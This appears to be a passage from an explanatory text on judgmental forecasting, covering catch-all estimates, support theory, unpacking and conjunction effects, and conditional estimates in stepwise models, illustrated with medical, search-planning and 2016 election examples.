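Students who gave the catch-all a small share might reasonably have assumed that whoever drew the tree knew about cars and had included every important cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation, which they call credibility, against two others. One was availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The words "all other problems" do little to remind someone of a faulty ignition switch. The other was ambiguity about where a cause belongs. If the starting-system branch is missing, for example, someone might count a loose cable between the battery and the starter as a battery problem.

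To separate the effects of availability, ambiguity and credibility, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the tree was, had people generate causes of the fault, and examined how they sorted causes into categories. Availability was a broad threat to the estimates, and ambiguity made them worse wherever the categories or causes were unclear. People had firm expectations about what a credible tree should contain, but those expectations caused none of the underestimation. A designer can therefore reduce ambiguity by writing clearer categories, but a more honest warning that the list is incomplete would probably not help much.

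Making people list more unnamed causes before they estimate the catch-all is meant to correct for poor availability, but it can lower their estimate. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who had to produce more reasons for failure gave the catch-all a smaller share than people who had to produce fewer. They seem to have taken the difficulty of thinking of many reasons as a sign that other problems were rare. In further experiments, this feeling of difficulty influenced people who knew little about the subject, while more knowledgeable people relied on the reasons they had recalled. A long brainstorming session is therefore safer with experts, but even they should write down specific new routes and estimate each one, instead of adjusting the catch-all by how hard the session felt.

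### Setting the catch-all from past surprises

A model may need catch-all entries for unnamed ways of succeeding as well as for unnamed problems. Kaufman's cryonics list had four for problems and none for ways of succeeding, which pushes the estimate down unless the chance of success by an unnamed route is negligible.

The history of technology can help forecasters find missing routes. Slovic and colleagues collected examples of how experts had overlooked or misjudged them. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. Dams and levees made floods rarer but encouraged people to build on flood plains, and average yearly losses rose. Examples like these can prompt a forecaster to ask whether one failure could disable something apparently unrelated, or whether a safety measure will change how people behave.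 Because such examples are chosen to be instructive, they don't show how often experts miss a route.

For that, the forecaster needs a count. One method is to find similar past projects for which somebody wrote down the expected routes in advance, and to look at the cases in which every listed route failed. The share of those cases in which the outcome happened anyway is a starting estimate for the catch-all. If the vaccine forecaster finds 24 such cases, and in three of them a product reached the market by a route nobody had listed, the catch-all gets 3/24, or 12.5%, of the remaining probability:

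P(outcome) = 0.334 + 0.666 × 0.125 = 0.417

The lists have to be written before the results are known, because afterward people can easily persuade themselves that they had expected the surprising route all along. A short record without surprises does not justify setting the catch-all probability to zero. A simple correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one to the number of surprises and two to the number of cases, so no surprises in eight cases gives an estimate of 1/10. The rule assumes that every possible rate was equally plausible beforehand, so its estimate is far too high for something like a bridge collapse.

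For rare accidents, it is often easier to start from the overall failure rate. Slovic and colleagues reported in 1980 that about 1 in 300 new dams failed when the reservoir was first filled, and that engineers typically didn't calculate failure probabilities for new dams. Suppose an engineer does, and the named causes add up to 1 in 3,000. If the new dam is no safer than the earlier ones, the catch-all for other causes should be 1/300 − 1/3,000, or about 1 in 333, which is nine times the total for the named causes. A lower estimate may be right, but it needs a justification, such as unusually sound rock under the dam.

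Some outcomes have no useful record of either kind, so the catch-all has to be a guess. People's record of overconfidence suggests that a token 1% or 2% will often be too low. In experiments that Slovic and colleagues cite, people gave ranges that they were supposed to be 98% sure contained an unknown quantity, but the true value fell outside those ranges in 20% to 50% of cases. Those percentages are error rates for estimates of quantities, so they can't simply be used as catch-alls. It is more useful to try a low and a high catch-all and see whether the difference would change the decision. For the cattle vaccine, a catch-all of 5% of the remaining probability gives a total of 0.37 and one of 25% gives 0.50, so a company that would build its factory at either total doesn't need a better guess.

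## How the detail of a description changes its judged probability

Replacing "all other problems" with a list of named problems usually raises the total probability that people give them, even though the problems are the same. Such details can affect every part of a stepwise model, including the main question and the wording of each stage. Their effect depends on whether they list alternatives or add stages, which are easy to confuse.

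Listing alternatives, or unpacking, means replacing a general description with the ways it can come true. For example, "the cattle vaccine never goes on sale" becomes "the laboratory finds no candidate, or the candidate fails its field trials, or the government refuses permission, or something else prevents the sale". Both versions cover the same cases, so they should get the same probability.

Adding stages makes the description narrower. "An outbreak alarms farmers, and the vaccine goes on sale" excludes every case in which the vaccine goes on sale without an outbreak, so it cannot be more likely than "the vaccine goes on sale".

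| Kind of detail | Change in the description | Correct effect on the probability | Common effect on people's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing alternatives | A becomes "A1 or A2 or any other A" | None | A rise, though some lists cause a fall |
| Adding stages | B becomes "A and B" | A fall, or no change | A rise, if A seems a likely cause of B |

### Support theory

The main account of the first kind of detail is support theory, which Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, built on the idea that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has some support, written s, which is the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. If exactly one of two descriptions A and B must be true, the judged probability of A is its share of the total support:

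P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Unlike a probability, support has no upper limit, and new evidence can raise it for A and B at once.

The theory's other main assumption concerns unpacking. Suppose A can happen in two ways, A1 and A2, which cover all of A and cannot both occur. Then, as Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, set it out:

s(A) ≤ s(A1 or A2) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2)

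The first inequality means that naming the alternatives raises support or leaves it unchanged. "Joe will fly to Miami this year for business or for pleasure" seems at least as well supported as "Joe will fly to Miami this year", because the list may remind people of a possibility or make it more prominent. The second inequality means that judging each alternative separately gives at least as much total support as judging the list as a whole.

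For example, a manager sees equally strong evidence that a product will be late and that it will be on time, so each outcome has a support of 3. The manager judges the probability of a delay to be 3/6, or 50%. A colleague then lists the ways the product could be late, and the support for a delay rises to 4.5. The manager now judges the probability of a delay to be 4.5/7.5, or 60%, despite having learned nothing new.

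In Tversky and Koehler's best-known example, people estimated the probability that a death in the United States had various causes. One group put the chance of a natural cause at 58%. Estimates for the parts were 18% for cancer, 22% for a heart attack and 33% for any other natural cause, which add up to 73%. Judging a whole to be less likely than the sum of its parts is called subadditivity.

The theory also explains why separate estimates for a complete list of possibilities tend to add up to more than 100%. Someone judging one possibility groups the others together, and the group gets less support than its members would get separately. Suppose three suspects each have a support of 1, but "someone else did it" gets only 1.5 instead of 2. Each suspect's judged probability of guilt is 1/2.5, or 40%, for a total of 120%. With only two suspects, there are no others to group together, and the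 formula gives a total of exactly 100%.

Evidence that fits every possibility can push the total of people's probability estimates further above 100%. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, told 115 people that a student was majoring in one of four social sciences, named a course the student had taken, and asked them to judge the probability of each major. All but seven gave totals above 100%. The totals were higher for courses that suited all four majors, such as statistics, than for courses that suited none of them well, such as modern physics.

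The researchers suggest that people discount the alternatives more steeply when the possibility in front of them looks strong. In their model, the combined support for the alternatives to A shrinks by a factor w:

w = 1 − b × s(A)

Here b is a positive number that sets how steep the discount is. Suppose b = 0.1 and each of four majors has a support of 1. Then w is 0.9, the discount reduces the combined support for the other three majors from 3 to 2.7, and each major's judged probability is 1/(1 + 2.7), or 27%. The total is 108%. If a new fact raises the support for every major to 3, w drops to 0.7, each probability rises to 32%, and the total rises to 129%. Similarly, a forecaster who researches every way a project could fail, and finds some evidence for each, may come to think all of them more likely.

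### Physicians and search planners

Professional knowledge does not remove these effects. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a young woman with pain in the lower right abdomen to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half saw a longer list that also included appendicitis and two other diagnoses. Doctors with the short list gave a 50% probability to everything other than gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy, while those with the long list gave 69%. The probability of gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one. Pain in the lower right abdomen is a classic sign of appendicitis, so the doctors who saw the short list surely knew it was possible. They seem to have given it less weight because it was not on the list.

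The same researchers asked 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man who had had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these had to happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but the averages add up to 164%.

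To test whether the excess arose because people inflate the probability of whatever they are asked about, the researchers gave the case to 149 medical students. Half estimated the chance that the man would survive his stay in hospital, and half estimated the chance that he would die there. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%, so the excess disappeared when there were only two possibilities, as support theory predicts.

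Detail also affected decisions. Another 148 medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache. When the description named five possible diagnoses, 32% of the students recommended a brain scan. When it named only sinusitis, which rarely calls for a scan, 20% recommended one.

*Medicine in words and numbers*, a later survey using three other medical cases, found subadditivity in all of them, whether people answered in words or in numbers. Subadditivity may not even require verbal descriptions. In *Dissecting Bayes*, people saw samples of 5 or 30 points and estimated the probability of different regions. Their estimates for two separate regions generally added up to more than their estimate for the combined region. (The article calls this result "super-additive" because the parts exceed the whole, but support theorists call the same pattern subadditive.) Forgotten diagnoses or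 causes cannot explain that result. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* offers a different explanation, that people judge each probability from a small mental sample of cases.

The probability people give a whole can differ greatly from the total they give its parts. In *Cognition in the woods*, Hill (2012) gave a map problem to 32 people experienced in planning searches for lost hikers and hunters. Search planners divide the map into segments, give each a probability, and reserve some probability for the "rest of the world" outside the search area. In Hill's invented case, a deer hunter had disappeared in a forest bounded mostly by water, with only five places where he could have got out.

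Half the planners first estimated the overall chance that the hunter had left the area, and their average was 19%. They then estimated the chance of each of the five exits separately, and these estimates added up to 72%. When Hill asked for the overall chance again, the average rose only to 22%. A stepwise model that added up the five exits would have given a chance almost four times as high as the planners' first direct estimate.

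The other planners unpacked the inside of the search area into five segments. Their estimates for the segments added up to 107%, although they had first given the whole area 82%. Across both groups, 25 of the 32 planners gave the parts a higher total probability than they had given the whole, but only 11 then raised their overall estimate. Experience did not obviously protect planners from raising their estimates. Of the 16 most experienced, 8 did so, compared with 3 of the other 16, a difference that could be due to chance.

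According to Hill, real searches most often fail to find someone in reasonable time because the person has left the search area and the planners have been too slow to extend it. These effects make that mistake more likely, because planners usually examine the inside of the area piece by piece and treat everything outside it as a single catch-all.

### When a list lowers the estimate

Some lists of examples make an event seem less likely, although support theory implies that unpacking should never do this. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) asked 162 students questions such as how likely it was that Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, hates some types of pets. Some students read a version that named a typical example, "tarantulas or some other types of pets", and others read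 one that named an atypical example, "horses or some other types of pets". Both versions describe the same event as the original question.

Across all the questions, the average estimate was 56% with no example, 57% with a typical example and 45% with an atypical one. Students who memorised a list containing an atypical example, "horses", and then answered the plain question gave an average of 55%, so the example lowered the estimate only when it was part of the description.

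Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, reported the same pattern. For instance, people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease". The researchers proposed that people interpret descriptions narrowly. "A disease" makes people think of common killers such as cancer. The listed examples replace those killers in their minds instead of adding to them, and the phrase "any other disease" does too little to remind people of the common ones.

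By this account, an atypical example lowers the estimate only if the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the examples it displaces. If the evidence is stronger, the estimate should rise. Typical examples change the estimate little because people were already thinking of them. Estimates rise most clearly when a list names something important that people had overlooked. In one experiment, people thought "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" more likely than "not a guilty verdict", probably because many had forgotten that juries can fail to agree.

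The variety of the examples in a description also affects its judged probability. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai, in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, asked how likely an Italian businessman was to travel to a European city in the next month. Some descriptions named similar cities (Warsaw, Budapest and Prague) and others named more varied ones (Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki), each followed by "or some other European city". In four experiments with 1,115 participants, descriptions with varied examples got higher estimates overall than those with similar ones. In the first experiment, descriptions with no examples fell in between.

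A forecaster who lists three chemical problems that could make the laboratory fail may therefore get a lower estimate of failure than one who lists a chemical, a financial and a legal problem. Starting the list with rare mishaps, such as a flood, could make failure seem less likely than it would with no list.

Superadditivity, in which the judged probabilities of the parts add up to less than that of the whole, also appears when people have weak evidence for every possibility. In a 1999 experiment by Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, one group judged how likely it was that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than gasoline, and another group judged the reverse. The two groups' average answers added up to less than 100%. Most people know little about either freezing point, so both claims may have seemed unsupported. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence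 analysts* reports a similar shortfall among analysts, whose estimates for two categories that covered every case added up to 91% on average before they learned to organise the information and 99% afterwards.

Support theory's basic formula cannot produce either shortfall, because with two possibilities the shares must add up to 100%. The theory's predictions are most reliable when people have some evidence for every possibility and the list names important ones. People forecasting new technologies often lack that evidence, so the effect of a more detailed description is harder to predict.

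### Equal shares among the listed categories

The number of categories on a list can influence probability estimates even if the list doesn't remind anyone of a possibility they had overlooked. People with little evidence tend to start by dividing the probability equally among the listed categories, and then adjust too little. Fox and Clemen (2005) call this partition dependence, because the result depends on how the list partitions the possibilities.

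The Stanford doctors' figures fit this idea in part. They gave gastroenteritis 31% on the short list of three categories, where an equal share would be 33%, and 16% on the long list of six, where an equal share would be 17%. However, they gave "none of the above" 50% on the short list, so they were not simply dividing 100% equally among the categories. The experiment cannot show how much of the change came from equal shares and how much from seeing the word "appendicitis".

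A simple formula captures the pull toward equal shares. If a list has n categories, and k is the weight a person gives to an equal division:

estimate = k × (1/n) + (1 − k) × (estimate from the evidence alone)

Suppose the evidence gives the cattle vaccine a 0.40 chance of going on sale, and k is 0.3. With two categories, "goes on sale" and "does not", the estimate is 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.40, or 0.43. If the forecaster divides failure into four categories, making five in all, the estimate falls to 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.40, or 0.34. Merging or splitting undisputed categories therefore changes the estimated chance of success by nine percentage points.

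A forecaster who knows nothing about the possibilities can reasonably start by dividing the probability equally among them, but there is usually more than one natural way to list them. It therefore makes sense to repeat the estimate with a different list. If the answer changes a lot, the forecaster probably has little evidence and has been relying on how the question was laid out.

### Adding stages to a story

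Adding stages to a story can produce a plainer error, the conjunction fallacy that Fischhoff found with spinners. Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) reports a survey of 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the other estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The geometric mean estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

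The forecasters likewise gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption an average probability of 0.22% on its own and 0.36% when it came with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Students made the same error, giving a 2.2% chance to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people and a 3.1% chance to a California earthquake that caused such a flood.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that when a scenario includes a cause and its effect, people tend to judge a conditional probability. They more naturally ask how likely a suspension would be after an invasion than how likely both events are. If a forecaster gives an invasion a 1% chance, and a suspension a 30% chance if there is an invasion, the chance of both is only 0.3%, but the forecaster may anchor on the 30% and give a higher answer. A stepwise model avoids this mistake by multiplying the 1% by the 30%.

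To test how much the causal link mattered, the researchers asked students about a man picked at random from a health survey. Of the students, 58% judged "he has had one or more heart attacks and is over 55" more probable than "he has had one or more heart attacks". Only 29% chose the combination when the heart attacks and the age described two unrelated men, so that each fact was as common as before but one no longer helped explain the other.

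These results also show the limits of Nilsson and colleagues' weighted-average formula, which fitted many estimates for pairs of marbles. An average of two probabilities can be higher than the lower one but never higher than both, so the formula can't explain why people judge a combination more likely than either of its parts. In another problem, a college runner had a best time of 4:06 for the mile. Of 96 students, 48% thought he was more likely to both run the second half-mile under 1:55 and finish under four minutes than to do either. A fast second half would explain a mile under four minutes, and that explanation seems to have made the combination more convincing than its parts.

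Psychologists still disagree about why people make this error, and even about whether it is one. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* calls it remarkable that no explanation is generally accepted, and lists misunderstood wording as one possibility. Someone who sees "heart attack" beside "heart attack and over 55" might take the first to mean a heart attack at 55 or younger. This kind of misreading can't explain the forecasters' answers about Poland, because each forecaster saw only one version.

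Mentioning the invasion may have worked partly as a reminder. Some forecasters in the first group may not have thought of any event that could end diplomatic relations, whereas the second group's question included one, even though it described a narrower outcome. The smaller effect of detail in the oil question supports this explanation, because a price rise comes to mind anyway as a cause of lower consumption. If so, part of the error was that the first group's estimate of 0.14% was too low, because those forecasters had missed a way the outcome could happen.

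Tversky and Kahneman accept that a scenario can stimulate the imagination and can show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using its plausibility as a measure of its probability. A political analyst can make a forecast more convincing by adding a motive and a likely consequence, but each addition is another claim that could be wrong.

### Listing the parts of a task

A list of stages can also make success seem less likely, if people treat the stages as work to be done. Kruger and Evans (2004) asked people how long various jobs would take, including holiday shopping and formatting a document. People who first broke a job into its parts gave longer estimates, which reduced the usual tendency to underestimate the time needed. The effect was larger for jobs with many parts.

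Estimates of completion time depend on the choice of examples, just as judged probabilities do. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai note that later work on completion estimates supported the predictions about typical and atypical examples. Naming a few unusual, quick parts of a job can therefore make the whole job seem shorter.

When a forecast has a deadline, a longer completion time means a lower chance of success. Listing the permits, trials and factory inspections the cattle vaccine needs will probably make it seem less likely to be on sale by the end of 2035, while a vivid account of an outbreak that leads the government to hurry the vaccine through will probably make it seem more likely. Before asking for a probability, the forecaster should check whether the description lists the steps required or tells a story about how the event happens.

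### Describing success and failure in equal detail

Listing obstacles tends to lower the estimate of success, and listing routes to success tends to raise it. Suppose, in support theory's terms, that success and failure each start with a support of 3. If listing obstacles raises the support for failure to 4.5, the estimate of success falls from 50% to 40%. If listing routes instead raises the support for success to 4.5, the estimate rises to 60%. If the forecaster makes both lists, both supports are 4.5 and the estimate returns to 50%.

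Many stepwise models describe only one side of the question in detail. Kaufman's cryonics model listed obstacles but no alternative routes. This layout encourages a low estimate even if the alternatives are negligible. An enthusiast's business plan has the opposite bias when it describes five sources of revenue but groups every danger under the single heading "risks".

Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to break up broad categories and compare possibilities at similar levels of specificity, instead of comparing one named diagnosis with everything else. A forecaster can do this at each stage. One list might give reasons the cattle vaccine would be permitted, such as an outbreak, pressure from farmers and approval in a neighbouring country. The other might give reasons it would not, such as side effects, lost exports and a change of government. Each list should start with the most important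 items, cover different kinds of causes and end with a catch-all.

Each side should receive the same effort and level of detail, but the lists can differ in length. Twelve minor obstacles can matter less than two broad routes, and forecasters should not invent routes to even out the lists when a project has few realistic ones. For teams, Hill suggests that half the search planners unpack the inside of the search area while the other half unpack the ways the person could have left it. Hill warns that unpacking only the ways out could cause the reverse mistake, with searchers abandoning the right area too soon.

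When people assign different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event, at least one estimate must be wrong. The difference alone doesn't reveal which, but outside evidence sometimes can. More than 90% of deaths in the United States have natural causes, so the estimates of 58% and 73% were both too low, and the detailed question brought people closer to the truth. Detail had the opposite effect for the heart attack patient. The physicians' average estimate for every outcome was higher than the rate in the medical literature, so focusing on one outcome at a time made them less accurate.

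Making the estimates consistent doesn't necessarily make them accurate. Dividing each of the physicians' averages by 1.64 makes them add up to 100% and lowers the chance of living more than ten years from 69% to 42%, but this correction is right only if the physicians overestimated all four outcomes by the same factor. In the Polish case, neither an invasion nor a suspension of relations happened in 1983, but a single year without either event is almost equally compatible with estimates of 0.14% and 0.47%.

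Without such evidence, the forecaster can at least ask why the more detailed wording changed the estimate. If it included a real possibility that the forecaster had overlooked, such as a hung jury, the forecaster has good reason to keep the change. If the forecaster already knew about everything on the list, the added detail does not justify a different number, and the forecaster has to choose between the two estimates using past cases or evidence about the particular stage.

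## Estimating each stage given the earlier ones

After wording each stage, the forecaster has to estimate its probability. The hard part is working out how else the world might differ from today's if the earlier stages had happened.

### Supposing that the earlier stages happened

To estimate the chance that the government permits the cattle vaccine, the forecaster supposes that the laboratory has found a candidate and that the candidate has passed its field trials, then asks what would explain this. The disease may be easier to vaccinate against than anyone thought, which makes little difference to permission. Or the agriculture ministry may have paid for unusually large trials, in which case it wants a vaccine and permission is more likely than it looks today. The forecaster weighs these explanations and revises every belief that the permission estimate depends on.

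Forecasters can easily skip the search for an explanation when they suppose that an earlier stage has happened. In *Four Approaches to Supposition*, Eva, Shear and Fitelson distinguish supposing in the indicative mood from supposing in the subjunctive. "If it turns out that the vaccine passed its trials" is indicative and treats the result as news, which has causes to consider. "If the vaccine were to pass its trials" is subjunctive and can mean changing that one fact while leaving the rest of the world as it is. The chain rule needs the indicative kind. A forecaster who uses the subjunctive kind learns nothing about the rest of the world from the trial's success.

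### Silver's six stages

Yudkowsky thought that Nate Silver had made roughly this mistake. In his August 2015 article "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", Silver, who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination: an early free-for-all, a period of heightened scrutiny, the first contests in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates (who formally choose the nominee at the party's convention) and an endgame. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each stage. Multiplying the six chances gives 1/64, or about 2%.

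By mid-March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's estimates implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, put the chance at about 75%. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had pictured Trump as he was the previous August trying to collect delegates in the spring, and had not asked what he would believe about Trump after watching him win for months.

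According to HuffPost, the market price stood at about 81% at the end of February, stayed in the 70s for most of March and then fell by 19 points in a week. At the start of April, Silver argued that the betting odds, then 56%, made little sense (quoted in Political Wire, 2016). Bettors also saw a 63% chance that the convention would need more than one ballot, and Silver expected Trump to lose if it did. Even on that view, those odds gave Trump a 37% chance of winning on the first ballot, well above 25%.

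The last two stages also depended on each other less than Silver's list suggests. If passing the fifth stage meant collecting a majority of delegates, Trump could fail it and still be nominated at a contested convention. Rothschild (2016), in *The prediction markets were right about Tuesday's primaries*, split a mid-March market estimate of 80% into a 64% chance of winning on the first ballot and a 16% chance of winning at a contested convention. Yudkowsky thought that missing routes had not played a critical part in Silver's forecast, but the contested convention accounted for a fifth of the market's estimate.

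The gap between 25% and 75% counts against Silver's estimates for the late stages, but less than it first appears. A conditional probability given in August is an average over all the ways Trump might have survived until March, including narrow escapes that would have left him weak. If 25% was the right average, his chance could have been 75% or more in up to a third of those cases.

Trump's eventual victory is even weaker evidence on whether 2% was a reasonable starting estimate, and Yudkowsky himself allowed that a low initial probability "might not have been crazy". Silver later explained that the early figures were subjective odds and did not come from a statistical model (Morris, 2016, *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*). The modern nomination process dates only from 1972, so there was too little data to build such a model.

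Silver came to think that 10% to 12% would have been a fairer starting estimate. According to a reader of a blog post by the election forecaster Sam Wang, the reasoning was that six or eight comparable candidates had run before and all had lost, which gives 1/8 or 1/10 by Laplace's rule. In that post, *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, Wang (2016) doubted that Silver would have revised the figure if Trump had lost. A win is six times as likely at 12% as at 2%, so it does favour the higher estimate, but anyone who chooses a number after the result can find one that fits it better.

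### One cause behind several stages

Suppose a jar holds 100 jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue, with each colour equally likely. The chance that any one bean is blue is 1/3. Someone who multiplies 1/3 by itself 100 times concludes that the chance of drawing 100 blue beans is about 2 in 10⁴⁸. The true chance is 1/3, because if the first bean is blue, all the others are too.

Most stages have a looser connection. Suppose that a candidate passes every stage at the same rate r, that the stages are independent once r is known, and that the forecaster has no idea what r is, so that every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. For a given r, the chance of six successes is r⁶. Averaging over all the possible rates gives

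P(six successes) = ∫₀¹ r⁶ dr = 1/7

The same method gives the conditional probabilities. After k successes and no failures, the chance of passing the next stage is the average of rᵏ⁺¹ divided by the average of rᵏ:

P(next success given k successes) = [1/(k + 2)] / [1/(k + 1)] = (k + 1)/(k + 2)

| Stages passed so far | Chance of passing the next | Chance of passing all that remain | The same, at a fixed 50% per stage |
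|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/7 (14%) | 1/64 (1.6%) |
| 1 | 2/3 | 2/7 (29%) | 1/32 (3%) |
| 2 | 3/4 | 3/7 (43%) | 1/16 (6%) |
| 3 | 4/5 | 4/7 (57%) | 1/8 (13%) |
| 4 | 5/6 | 5/7 (71%) | 1/4 (25%) |
| 5 | 6/7 | 6/7 (86%) | 1/2 (50%) |

In both models, a forecaster who considers any one stage in isolation should give it 50%. The ninefold difference in the top row arises entirely because each success is evidence of a higher rate. Candidates with low rates mostly drop out early, so one who has passed four stages probably has a high rate.

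This calculation illustrates the mechanism and is not a fitted model of the election. Nobody had reason to think the same rate applied to both a period of press scrutiny and a delegate count, so 71% being close to the market price is not evidence for the model.

A different shared cause can even reconcile Silver's 2% with a high estimate in March. Many commentators in 2015 relied on a theory from political science that party leaders effectively choose the nominee. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 39 in 40 chance that the leaders can stop an outsider, who then passes each stage with probability 0.30, and a 1 in 40 chance that they can't, in which case the outsider passes each stage with probability 0.95. The chance of passing all six is

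(39/40) × 0.30⁶ + (1/40) × 0.95⁶ = 0.019

After four successes, the probability that the leaders are powerless has risen from 2.5% to 72%, and the chance of passing the last two stages is 68%. This forecaster starts with almost the same low estimate as Silver but, unlike him, abandons the theory behind it after the four successes.

Stages can share a cause even when they look unrelated. Before computers could make pictures from written descriptions, a sceptic might have listed drawing hands, drawing birds and choosing pleasing colours as separate hurdles. The same general method of training eventually overcame them all, though it took several generations of models. Similarly, one flood can disable both a pump and its backup.

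### Whether people adjust enough

Yudkowsky suspected that even forecasters who know they need conditional probabilities don't adjust their estimates enough, because imagining a surprise changes people's minds less than experiencing one.

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on LessWrong, proposes an explanation. People often build a stepwise model because someone else thinks the outcome is likely. If the early stages succeed, that is evidence for the other person's whole view of the world, including the parts that bear on later stages. But the forecaster can see that this view led to good predictions without understanding it, and so goes on estimating from their old view.

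The post compares this forecaster to a trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. By Thursday the trader should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing, even with a new argument unrelated to the other three companies. The post also finds signs of shared assumptions in reviewers' stage estimates for the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report on AI risk.

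Silver's forecast is a poor test of this idea because he was also slow to adjust to successes he had seen. In early January 2016 he still gave Trump only a 12% or 13% chance, while The Week's *Donald Trump is now the betting markets' favorite* reported betting odds of 34% less than three weeks before the Iowa vote. *Did data journalism lose* (Wang, 2016) attributes FiveThirtyEight's reluctance to change its position to motivated reasoning, the tendency to reject disagreeable evidence. To isolate the effect of imagination, an experiment has to tell some people a fact and ask others to suppose it.

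*Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012) compared learning a result with supposing it, using 60 Princeton students and the 1992 presidential election. One group watched the experimenter look up whether Bill Clinton had won or lost a swing state, then estimated the chance of the same result in a second state. Another group only supposed the first result, and a third estimated the second state with no information about the first. The average estimates were 64% for students who learned the result, 53% for those who supposed it and 51% for those with no information. Clinton had the same result in both states in 60% of the pairs. Supposing a result therefore barely changed the students' estimates, and that group's Brier score of 0.25 was the same as they would have got by answering 50% every time.

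In the researchers' two experiments with decks of cards, students who supposed what was on one half of a card were again less accurate about the other half than students who saw the first half. In one of the experiments, however, the students who supposed gave answers further from 50% than the others did, so supposing did not make them more cautious.

A larger experiment points more clearly to under-adjustment. Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024), in *Contingent Belief Updating*, told 450 people that a computer had picked one of two bags with different mixtures of blue and orange balls, and had drawn a ball from it. Some saw the ball's colour and estimated the chance that it came from each bag. Others made the same estimate for a colour they only imagined. The average error was 7.2 percentage points for people who saw the ball and about 11 for those who imagined one colour.

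To measure how strongly people responded to the evidence, the researchers used a formula that applies when both bags are equally likely at the start:

odds after the evidence = (strength of the evidence)^α

The strength is how many times more likely that colour is from one bag than from the other. A perfect reasoner has an α of 1. The estimated α was 0.76 for people who saw the ball and 0.63 for people who imagined it. By this formula, a ball that should raise the probability of a bag from 50% to 80% raises it to 74% when people see it and to 71% when they imagine it. Of the 38 economists the researchers asked, only one predicted that people who considered both colours in advance would make less accurate estimates than people who saw a ball.

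People sometimes adjust too much rather than too little. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. A forecaster may therefore read too much into an early success that almost everyone expected, and too little into one that should have overturned a theory. Aina and colleagues deliberately left weak evidence out of their experiment.

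Each question in these experiments covered one piece of evidence, but a stepwise model can compound the error across stages. Suppose the shared-rate model is correct, but at each stage the forecaster moves only halfway from 1/2 to the right conditional probability. The six estimates are then 0.50, 0.58, 0.63, 0.65, 0.67 and 0.68. Each of the last five looks like a sensible adjustment for earlier success, but the product of all six is 5%, when it should be 14%.

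### When early success is bad news

Adjusting too little for the success of earlier stages leaves the overall probability estimate too low when that success makes later stages more likely, and too high when it makes them less likely.

Deadlines often have this effect, because each stage uses up time. Suppose the laboratory has a 0.30 chance of finding a candidate vaccine by 2029, which leaves plenty of time for trials before the end of 2035, and a 0.30 chance of finding one only in 2033. The trials finish successfully in time with probability 0.80 after an early discovery and 0.20 after a late one. Early and late discovery are equally likely, so if the laboratory finds a candidate, the trials have a 0.50 chance of succeeding in time. A forecaster who pictures trials with no time pressure will say 0.80 and put the chance of passing both stages at 0.48 instead of 0.30. HuffPost made a similar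 point in April 2016, when it said that Trump's odds would probably rise if he won New York, but perhaps not back to 70%, because he would have less time left to collect delegates.

Success can also provoke opposition. Foreign governments have little reason to ban meat from vaccinated cattle until a vaccine works, and a new technology may attract strict regulation only once it becomes powerful enough to worry people. In politics, a win can help a rival. When John Kasich won the Ohio primary in March 2016, his chance of nomination fell from 11% to 8%. Rothschild points out that the win split the vote against Trump by keeping three candidates in the race, and that the contested convention Kasich needed had become less likely that day.

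How a project passed its early stages also affects the estimate for later ones. A development team may have survived three serious faults by repairing each after it appeared. That record is encouraging if the fourth fault is also repairable, but it is a bad sign if the fourth would be fatal the first time it appeared, because the team has never caught a fault in advance.

### Estimating within versions of the world

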